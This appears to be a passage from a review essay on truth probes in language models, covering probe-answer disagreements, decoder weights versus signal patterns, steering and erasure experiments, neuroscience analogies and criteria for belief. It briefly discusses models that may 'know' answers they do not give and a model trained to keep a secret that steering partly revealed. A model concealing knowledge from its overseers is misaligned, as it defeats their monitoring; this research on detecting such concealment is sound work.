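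They then tried an artificial task with strings of letters. One string "implied" another if both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a later position in half of the strings at random, so c was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this useless information, which suggests that large language models have plenty of room for it. *Amnesic Probing* (2021) removed properties from BERT's activations and similarly found that how well a probe decoded a property did not predict how important the property was for the model's task.

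These experiments are less worrying for truth than for tense or the letter c, because tense and letters are present in the input and a network may fail to discard them. A network has to compute whether Denver is in Vietnam, and training is more likely to produce that computation if it helps predict text. But a feature that helps predict some texts may not affect the answer to a particular question.

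### When the probe and the answer disagree

Burns and colleagues' probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers took such gaps to mean that models "know" the truth but say something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at individual disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared linear probes on the final layer with the probabilities that the models gave to possible answers. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

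| Method | Yes-no questions (BoolQ) | Science questions (SciQ) | Factual claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues used the word "deception", which they put in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe gave high confidence to the right answer and the model gave high confidence to the wrong one. They add that even these cases don't show an intention to deceive. Such cases were common only in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the model gave high confidence to the wrong answer while the probe's confidence was low, or each did better on different questions. This explains why averaging their outputs helped on the science questions. If the probe had access to all the information behind the model's answer, adding that answer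 would have helped little.

Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The comparison was also uneven because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, it outperformed the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

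A probe trained on correct answers may even solve the problem itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained simple probes to predict the correct result of a calculation and got more than 90% accuracy. The model may compute the right result even when it outputs a wrong one, but the activations also contain the numbers in the question, so the probe may have learned to do the calculation from them. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't fully justify the first explanation.

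The gap between probe and answer also depends on the dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that on three standard question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as reading its activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, asking gave 0.48 and reading the activations gave 0.93. The paper's explanation is that the model confidently believes the misconceptions. If so, it is puzzling that its activations reveal the right answers. The probe may have learned from its labels what misconceptions tend to sound like.

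*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. The model's own activations gave no advantage on the full mathematics test sets, and on factual questions they were no better than another model's in two of three cases. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be question difficulty, which any capable model's activations can reflect. Another model's activations can't have produced the answer, so when they predict correctness equally well, a probe's success on the model's own activations is weak evidence that the decoded information is read out downstream.

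### Shared mistakes

The comparison of correct and incorrect trials has a close equivalent in models that judge their own answers. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then judge in a separate prompt whether their own answers were correct. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Among these, a probe that tracks correctness should score the correct answers higher, and one that tracks the model's judgement should score the wrong answers higher.

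Lu trained mass-mean probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it. Lu also separated the direction associated with the model's judgement from the one associated with correctness. The judgement direction transferred between subjects in every model, even after controlling for the answer's likelihood and length.

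In this respect, the probes resemble a decoder that makes the same mistakes as the person in the scanner. The model may use the signal the probes detect when it judges its answer, or the signal and the judgement may both depend on something earlier, such as how familiar the answer is. In either case, someone using such a probe to catch a model's errors would tend to miss those the model endorses. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which its judgements were confident.

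### Probe weights and signal patterns

The evidence so far comes from comparing scores with behaviour. In a language model, a researcher can also inspect the weights of the later layers to see what they respond to. This requires an accurate description of the truth signal, which the probe's own weights often don't provide.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurement channels:

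x₁ = signal + noise, and x₂ = noise.

Suppose channel x₁ contains a signal plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and channel x₂ contains only the same noise. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal perfectly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). It weights both channels equally in magnitude, even though the signal affects only the first and its pattern is therefore (1, 0). In another example from the same paper, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel that contains it. A surgeon who used decoder weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

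Decoder weights w can be converted into a pattern a with

a = Σₓw / Var(wᵀx),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise variance 4, then Σₓ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the variance of the decoder's output is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0).

The earlier example of truth and topic has this structure, with truth as the signal and topic as the noise. Logistic regression found the weights (1, −1), while the mass-mean direction was (2, 0), which matches the signal pattern except in length. The mass-mean direction matches the pattern in general because it is the difference between the two class averages, which is how Haufe and colleagues define the pattern for two classes. Applying their conversion to the corrected mass-mean probe gives back the uncorrected direction, again except for its length. For logistic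 regression, the match is only approximate.

A pattern can still mislead, because if true statements in a dataset mention India more often than false ones, the mass-mean direction will include the effect of mentioning India on the activations. Neither the decoder weights nor the pattern shows which direction the model uses downstream.

### Reading the weights of later layers

A unit in a later layer starts by computing a weighted sum rᵀx of the activation x, where r is the unit's vector of input weights. (Most models rescale the activation first, which complicates the calculation but not the idea.) If δ is the mass-mean direction, the average sum differs between true and false statements by rᵀδ. To see how clearly the unit separates them, the researcher compares this gap with how much the sum varies for other reasons. Here are three possible units in the example with truth and topic:

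| Unit's input weights | Gap between true and false | Standard deviation due to topic | Cosine with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −0.71 |

The unit with weights (0, 1) receives no information about truth, but apart from sign, its weights align with the probe's as closely as those of the unit with weights (1, 0). A researcher who compared the weights of later units only with a logistic regression probe could conclude that both units read out truth. Comparing those weights with the signal pattern avoids this mistake.

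The method is better at ruling out a route than at establishing one. In Llama 2-7B, each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to 128 before passing information on. Those 128 numbers stay the same when the activation changes along any of the other 3,968 directions, so if the truth pattern lies entirely among those directions, the head can't copy it to another token. The pattern could still influence which tokens the head draws on, because separate weights determine this. A signal that one component doesn't pick up may also reach another, since the layer has 31 other heads and other units, and later layers receive the output of earlier ones. Even a unit that receives the signal may have no effect on the model's output, because its nonlinear step blocks the signal or because nothing later uses the result.

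### From the last layer to the answer

The final step of a language model is simple enough to read exactly. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activation h by that token's own vector of weights. For a yes-no question, the difference between the two logits is

m = (w_YES − w_NO)ᵀh.

If the model always picks whichever of the two words scores higher, it answers "yes" whenever m is positive. The vector w_YES − w_NO is therefore the model's own readout direction for this answer, and finding it doesn't require training a probe.

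In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where information about the correct answer fails to reach a small model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 600 logical arguments, each once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single change in meaning. The model said that the conclusion followed in all 1,200 cases, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe at layer 18, tested on argument structures left out of training, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one, the AUROC was still about 0.90.

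This looks like a model that hides what it has worked out. But the difference m between the two logits also ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. With μ for the average final activation and u for the readout direction, m splits into two parts:

m = uᵀμ + uᵀ(h − μ).

Only the second part can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, because the first is the same for every question. The average of m was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so if m followed a normal distribution, it would fall below zero only about twice in a million questions. Information about validity therefore affected the logits but never the chosen word. Whether the model "reads out" this information depends on whether one counts the logits or the chosen word as the receiver.

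Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by subtracting a constant from m, which they did not fit to the argument structures they tested. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, moving the average of m almost exactly to zero and raising accuracy to 81.9% while largely preserving how m ranked the questions. GPT-J's 50.4% accuracy on CREAK may have a similar cause, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about 50% on balanced data, however well its logits rank the claims.

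Errors can also arise after the model computes its logits. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model had an AUROC of 0.980 for m, almost as high as the probe's 0.989. When it could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no", and it was less accurate than a model half its size.

Comparing the probe with m gives a useful diagnosis when a model's answers are no better than chance:

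| Probe's AUROC | AUROC of m | Likely problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place | Subtract a constant from m |
| High | About 0.5 | The readout direction misses the information | Use the activations directly |
| Low | Low | The activations contain no linearly decodable answer | None that relies on these activations |

Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the method finds hidden answers in every task. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. They chose the incorrect positions so that a position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for m and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.59 for m and 0.70 for the probe. The probe probably did not compute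 these answers itself from the numbers in the question, because checking whether two positions match is not a linear operation on their coordinates. The model seems to have partly computed the answer without all of that information reaching the logits.

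## Changing activations to test whether truth information is used

Comparing a probe's scores with a model's answers gives only indirect evidence that the model uses the decoded information. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. Neuroscientists do the equivalent with electrodes and drugs. Cicmil and Krug (2015) explain in *Playing the electric light orchestra* that some neurons may only reflect information that later stages ignore. For example, neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to a depth cue in which one eye's image has reversed contrast, yet the cue gives no coherent impression of depth.

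### Stimulating one brain area and silencing another

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. The monkeys reported the direction of the shared motion by looking at one of two lights. On half of the trials, while the dots were visible, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode in the middle temporal area (MT), the monkey's counterpart of V5/MT+, where neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction of motion.

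The current changed the monkeys' choices significantly at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those 30, it pushed choices towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. It had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction at one example site, and an extra 20.1% at another. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or vanished. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed choices in opposite directions, because the neurons at the two sites had opposite preferences.

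Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons gradually fire more or less as evidence for a choice builds up. They measured choice probability, which is an AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from a neuron's firing when the stimulus stays the same. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP looked much more closely involved in the decision. They then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons:

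| Area | Mean choice probability | Sessions with the area silenced | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

The drug did work in LIP. In a separate task where monkeys could freely choose between two targets, it made them choose the target on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP activity correlates with decisions about motion but does not appear critical for making them.

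A later study weakened this conclusion. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much of LIP in four monkeys as Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it was also weaker in later sessions. Other neurons had apparently taken over. Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and not found it, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working to hide the effect. Even the new results show mainly a bias towards one side, with no consistent change in the monkeys' sensitivity to the evidence.

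### Adding, erasing and swapping

In a language model, a researcher can make much more precise changes. Let x be an activation, θ a truth direction, and u = θ/‖θ‖ the same direction scaled to length 1. Suppose that the activations have an overall mean of zero. The researcher can then do one of the following:

1. Add a multiple of the direction: x′ = x + αθ.
2. Erase the activation's component along the direction, also called projecting it out: x′ = x − (uᵀx)u.
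3. Swap in the component from another input, whose activation is y: x′ = x + (uᵀy − uᵀx)u.

The model continues its computation from x′, and the researcher compares its output with the original one.

In the earlier example with truth and topic, the true statements are at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones are at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The mass-mean direction is (2, 0). Adding it to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the activation of the true statement on the same topic. Erasing the direction moves both statements to (0, 2), so later parts of the model cannot distinguish them.

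Swapping works well only if the two inputs match in other respects. If the false statement at (1, 2) takes its first entry from the true statement on the same topic, at (3, 2), it moves to (3, 2). If it takes the entry from the true statement on the other topic, at (−1, −2), it moves to (−1, 2). No real statement has that activation, and the first entry has moved in the "false" direction because topic also affects it.

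The choice of direction also matters for erasing. In this example, logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Erasing it leaves the true statements at (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the false ones at (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5), and a new linear probe could still get three of the four right. Researchers who erase probe directions therefore often train a new probe on what remains, erase its direction too, and repeat, a method called iterative nullspace projection. Erasing the mass-mean direction instead gives the two classes the same average. Logistic regression can then do no better on those data than assign every statement the same probability, though a nonlinear probe might still succeed.

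### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect LLaMA-2-13B's judgement by swapping activations between a false sentence about Chicago and a true one about Toronto. Three groups of activations changed the answer. The group above the city's name probably recorded which city it was, and the group at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer. Marks and Tegmark used the third group, above the statement's last word and full stop, to test their truth directions.

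Their prompts contained two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a new translation for the model to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. Let D be the average difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". The normalised indirect effect for false statements is

NIE = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

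It is 0 if the shift changes nothing and 1 if the model labels the shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. If D is −0.5 for false statements, 0.5 for true ones and 0.4 after the shift, the NIE is 0.9. These are some of the results for Llama 2, a 2023 model family that is now several generations old:

| Direction trained on | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
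|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

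The probes were trained on statements about cities, with no Spanish translations, yet changing activations along the probes' directions changed how the model labeled translations. This is fairly strong evidence that the model's answer depends on something the two kinds of statement share.

Interventions along the mass-mean direction worked far better than those along the logistic regression direction in the 13B model, although the two probes classified translations about equally well. Adding the mass-mean direction δ changes the input of a later unit with weights r by rᵀδ. This is exactly the average difference in that input between true and false statements, so the researcher doesn't need to know r.

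Part of the gap between the probes may also come from the size of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each step so that the probe itself would score the average false statement like the average true one. For a probe with weights w, that makes the step

(wᵀδ / wᵀw) w,

which is the projection of δ onto w and can't be longer than δ. In the example with truth and topic, the logistic regression step is (1, −1), and a unit that reads only the first entry gets half the change that the mass-mean step (2, 0) would give it.

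The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. Marks and Tegmark trained those probes on text that wasn't factual, half of it ending in the model's most likely next token and half in its hundredth most likely. The probes classified truth poorly, and did worse than chance on some datasets. But the mass-mean direction from this text had an NIE of 0.70 for false statements in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 of the direction trained on cities.

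A plausible reason is that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for plain translations, so pushing an activation towards "likely" could also push the model towards TRUE. Negated translations would be a better test, because the correlation there is −0.89. If the model's label depends on truth, a truth direction should still move false negated statements towards TRUE, while a likelihood direction should move them towards FALSE.

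Marks and Tegmark also found that changing the training data could make a probe more accurate while weakening its causal effect. When they added "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones, the mass-mean probe became more accurate on translations, but its NIE for false statements in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Moving a premise to change a conclusion

A direction may affect the word "TRUE" without the model using it in reasoning. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested for such use with pairs of related sentences from school science questions. In one pair, the premise is that December falls in winter in New York, and the conclusion is that New York's days are shortest in December. The researchers shifted the premise's activations in Llama 2 13B towards "false" at layers 8 to 14, without directly changing the conclusion's activations, and then used the same direction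 to score the conclusion.

Conclusions that followed from the premise became less probable by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that contradicted it became more probable. If the shift had only carried over to the later tokens, both kinds of conclusion would have become less probable. This difference suggests that the model combined the premise's position along the direction with how the premise and conclusion relate.

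This experiment also made every step as long as the mass-mean direction, and logistic regression still had the smallest effect. Shorter steps therefore can't fully explain its poor results. In the smaller 7B model, denying a premise instead of affirming it lowered the mass-mean probe's average score for supported conclusions from 0.86 to 0.52, so a shift of ten points is probably only part of the natural effect. The experiment measured the probe's score for the conclusion, not what the model would have answered.

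*Truth-value judgment in language models* describes inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Kenneth Li and colleagues that reduces hallucination by shifting activations in the truth direction while the model runs. More accurate answers are weaker evidence that the direction encodes truth, because steering can raise accuracy indirectly. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites research in which this happened when a model was steered towards reflection or towards changing course, directions that encode helpful reasoning habits rather than correctness itself.

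The best-known erasure study, *Amnesic Probing* (2021), erased grammatical properties from BERT, so it doesn't show what erasing truth information would do.

### Directions that detect well and steer badly

Newer experiments confirm that a direction that classifies truth well can be a poor way to change the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to separate two kinds of direction in Llama 3.3 70B. They first found directions that classify truth across all the domains they tested, such as definitions, logic and fiction. They then erased these and trained probes on one domain at a time, which gave directions that classify truth in that domain but whose accuracy falls towards chance in the others.

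Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The same erasure procedure produced both kinds of direction, so the difference is unlikely to come only from using probe weights in place of signal patterns. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model encodes a general truth signal without necessarily using it to produce true answers. If so, the general direction may do little to explain why a model answers as it does, even though it is the one people would most want for monitoring.

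*The Confidence Manifold* reports a direction that works for both detection and steering, though the steering effect is modest. On 617 TruthfulQA questions not used to find the direction, going from the strongest push towards "wrong" to the strongest push towards "right" raised Qwen2-7B's score by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction lowered the score by 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one lowered it by 0.3.

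Adarsh and colleagues got much larger effects with mass-mean directions. In three of their four models, steering switched the label from true to false, or the reverse, in almost all cases. It mostly failed to switch Qwen's labels, except on one group of datasets, where it switched every label. But they tried various layers and strengths, and choosing the best combination may have inflated its switching rate. Strong steering may also switch a label simply by making one word more likely.

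The effect can even reverse. Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between correct and wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B into one fixed vector and added it while the model answered multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias. The vector helped the correct answer more when the model already preferred that answer, but helped the wrong answer more when the model preferred a wrong one. It therefore seems to strengthen whatever the model already favours, though a researcher who tested only questions the model gets right would conclude that it promotes correctness.

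*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers one explanation for such differences. If C is the step that turns an activation h into scores for output words, adding a vector d gives approximately

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

The effect then depends on C(d), which is what the vector contributes through the output weights. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts on this basis. A place's continent was well aligned with the output weights, and steering changed its probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to whether a number is odd or even were hardly aligned, and steering typically changed their probability by less than 0.01. Some concepts were present at middle layers but could be steered only at late ones. The formula leaves out whatever later layers compute from the change, so it should be least reliable early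 in the network.

It's less clear whether a wide separation between two classes predicts good steering, and the evidence is correlational. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors, while *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple separation statistics were strong predictors across several model families. The results may differ because the papers measured separation differently. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used the distance between the two class averages, which can be large even when the classes overlap heavily.

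### Why an answer can change for the wrong reason

The simplest alternative explanation is that the direction affects the answer word and not the judgement behind it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) asks a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." It looks for directions that turn "No" into "Yes" when added to the model's activations on a false statement, and "Yes" into "No" when erased from its activations on a true one. A direction that only made the model more likely to answer "Yes" could pass both tests.

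The erasure test also has an ambiguous prediction. In the example with truth and topic, erasing the truth direction puts a statement halfway between true and false. The model's answer then depends on its default, so a model that tends to say "Yes" might keep saying it even though it had been using the truth signal.

A large change can also move activations outside the range that the model normally produces. If the activations for true and false statements differ by δ on average, adding 10δ shifts an activation by ten times that difference. The later layers were never trained on such inputs, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally operate.

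A swap can open a pathway that the model never uses, even if the activation stays within its normal range along the direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits this finding to Makelov and colleagues (2023). For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later unit reads it. The second entry is always 0, but a later unit would output TRUE if that entry were positive. True statements are then at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the model's answer doesn't depend on truth.

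Now take the direction (1, 1). A probe along it classifies every statement correctly. Swapping the component along it from a true statement into a false one gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),

and the model says TRUE. The direction passes both the probe test and the swap test by combining an entry that carries the information but has no effect with an entry that has an effect but carries no information. Swapping the whole activation exposes the problem, since (1, 0) in place of (−1, 0) changes nothing. So does adding the mass-mean direction, (2, 0).

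A researcher is most likely to find such a direction by searching for one that changes the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* notes that some steering vectors are found this way, without a classifier or class averages. Their success at changing the output is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses them.

More flexible methods make the problem worse. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of a network, and check whether swapping those parts changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the result that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks. If the matching can be arbitrarily complex, it can produce an activation that leads to the predicted output when inserted. The matching then performs the computation that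 the researcher attributes to the network. This resembles a powerful probe memorising its labels, and running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful check here too.

### Why nothing may change

A model may use a truth signal even if erasing it leaves every answer the same. Suppose two entries of an activation vector both carry truth, so that true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), and the model answers TRUE when the sum of the entries is positive. Erasing the first entry leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the sum halves but no answer changes. A researcher who records only the chosen word would miss this effect, which would appear as a halved difference between the TRUE and FALSE logits.

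Redundancy on this scale is realistic. Ying and colleagues extracted five orthogonal directions, each accurate across all of their domains, so erasing any one of them would leave plenty of information for later layers. Erasing a direction at only one token has a similar limit, because later layers may be able to copy the information again from earlier tokens.

Some networks also compensate in ways that even the logits may not reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which removing one part of a model doesn't change its behavior because other pathways make up for the loss. The monkeys' brains adapted over hundreds of trials, but a model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate this way, so the backup pathways must already exist. Researchers can look for them by erasing several directions, layers or tokens together, though erasing more also makes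 the model more likely to fail for unrelated reasons.

Jeurissen and colleagues similarly conclude that if inactivating a brain area has no effect, this doesn't rule out a causal role for that area. They add that losing a function after silencing an area doesn't necessarily mean that the area performs it, because other areas may stop working properly without its input.

Adding a direction can fail even if the model uses the underlying information, because the intervention may be too crude. Cicmil and Krug describe patients in whom surgeons stimulated brain regions that respond to faces. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the sites caused either face-related hallucinations or brief difficulty naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating a well-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light, possibly because these areas need a complex pattern of activity that a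 single electrode can't produce. Adding one vector to every activation may likewise fail to reproduce a signal that depends on the statement or is spread over several tokens.

### Controls for an intervention

A researcher can rule out many of these explanations by adding conditions in which the result should be different:

| Control | Expected result if the model uses the truth direction |
|---|---|
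| Random directions of equal length | Much smaller effects |
| Unrelated questions and reversed answer words | Other answers stay the same, and "yes" and "no" exchange roles when the question does |
| Several strengths in both directions | A steady change that starts at natural strengths and reverses with the sign |
| Swaps between real activations | An effect even when no activation leaves its normal range |

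*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a small experiment on a direction associated with knowing an answer. Subtracting the direction raised the share of questions on which the model denied knowing the answer from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave those answers in a separate check. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points, and answers to general-knowledge questions did not change. At twice the strength, the model denied knowing 17 of 20 answers. Adding the direction had no usable effect, so the evidence supports only half of the expected pattern.

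In the paper's second experiment, a model had learned to keep a fact secret. It revealed the secret more often when the researchers changed its activations along the direction than when they used a random direction. But this happened whether they added or subtracted the direction, which would be unexpected if it encoded knowledge. They used one random direction and 20 questions per condition, and they call the result only suggestive.

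One random direction is too few for a significance test. With B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), as in a permutation test. A single direction therefore can't give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 directions. The p-value below 0.001 in *The Confidence Manifold* comes from a narrower test of whether the learned direction's two extreme strengths give different results.

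Random directions may also be too weak a control. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. On average, a random direction would have only about 1% of its squared length within those 100 dimensions, and the rest may have little effect on later layers. A stronger control uses directions from the same activations, scaled to the length of the truth direction, such as the difference between two topics or between two groups of statements with shuffled labels.

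Reversing the answer words helps distinguish a change in the model's judgement from a push towards one word. If the prompt asks whether a statement is false, moving the statement's activations towards "true" should make "no" more likely. The experiments in MT had a similar safeguard. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes to one of two lights, but the lights' positions varied widely from site to site and were not systematically linked to a particular direction of motion. Newsome and colleagues therefore thought the current had very likely changed what the monkeys saw, not just where they tended to look.

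The natural unit for α, the strength of the change, is the average difference between activations for true and false statements. An effect that appears at α = 1 or below is more convincing than one that needs α = 10. Newsome and colleagues also used a natural unit, expressing the effect of the current as a percentage of moving dots. Jeurissen and colleagues gave one monkey different doses of a drug that silenced LIP, and larger doses produced clearly larger biases.

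Swapping real activations avoids exaggerated intervention strengths, but a whole activation carries more than truth information. When Marks and Tegmark replaced an activation from the Chicago sentence with one from the Toronto sentence, they also transferred information about the city. A researcher could instead take the activation from a true statement about Hanoi and insert it at the full stop of the false statement about Chicago. If the model then answers TRUE, the city's identity probably doesn't explain the answer. The researcher would still need to test a reversed question, because the inserted activation might make the model favor the word "TRUE" regardless of what is asked.

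## What representing truth requires beyond decodable and used information

A probe can find information that a model uses, but that information may be about something other than truth. In some thermostats, for example, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heater. Rooms are usually colder at night, so the bend also carries information about whether it is dark outside. An experimenter could decode "night" from the strip and show that straightening it switches the heater off, but the strip represents temperature, if it represents anything.

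A language model could have a similar signal for how often its training text asserted a claim. Most claims that are repeated often are true, so this signal would carry information about truth, and the model might rely on it to label statements TRUE or FALSE. A probe for the signal could transfer between topics, and shifting activations along the probe's direction would change the labels. For a popular misconception, the signal would be strong and the model would answer TRUE. It would then be unclear whether the model had misrepresented the claim as true or correctly represented it as common.

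### Room for error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it "should be possible (at least in principle)" for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as part of speech. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation is that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT can misrepresent parts of speech.

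The information criterion is the easiest to test. With Z for the label and h for the activation, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H measures uncertainty. A probe's expected log loss on new cases can't be lower than H(Z | h), so it sets a minimum for the information. If half the statements are true, the labels carry one bit of uncertainty, and a truth probe with a loss of 0.2 bits is evidence of at least 0.8 bits of information. A probe that detected only how common a claim is could achieve the same loss if common claims were true often enough.

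The third criterion separates representing something from merely carrying information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, so information in this sense, unlike a belief, can't be false. For Harding, an activation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a label it doesn't have. A researcher could look for such a case by taking a false statement that the model calls true, checking whether its activation lies on the "true" side of a probe's boundary, and testing whether moving the activation to the other side corrects the answer.

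Some philosophers would drop this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Harding describes the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

Whatever the right definition, researchers usually grade truth probes against the facts, which is a problem when the model itself is wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau, or something wrong. If the model believes the statement, a probe that reads this belief correctly is marked wrong, and training the probe on the correct label pushes it away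 from that belief.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state of a language model counts as belief-like. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and that helps determine the output. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

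*Accuracy* requires decoded beliefs to "be reasonably accurate on datasets where the LLM is expected to have true beliefs". If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them must be true. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where "true" coincides with properties like "true and easy to verify online".

*Coherence* means the scores should be consistent with the logical relations between sentences. If "Paris is in France" scores high, its negation should score low. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on sentences that combine several claims.

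*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the activations should work for every topic. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers would find hard to read.

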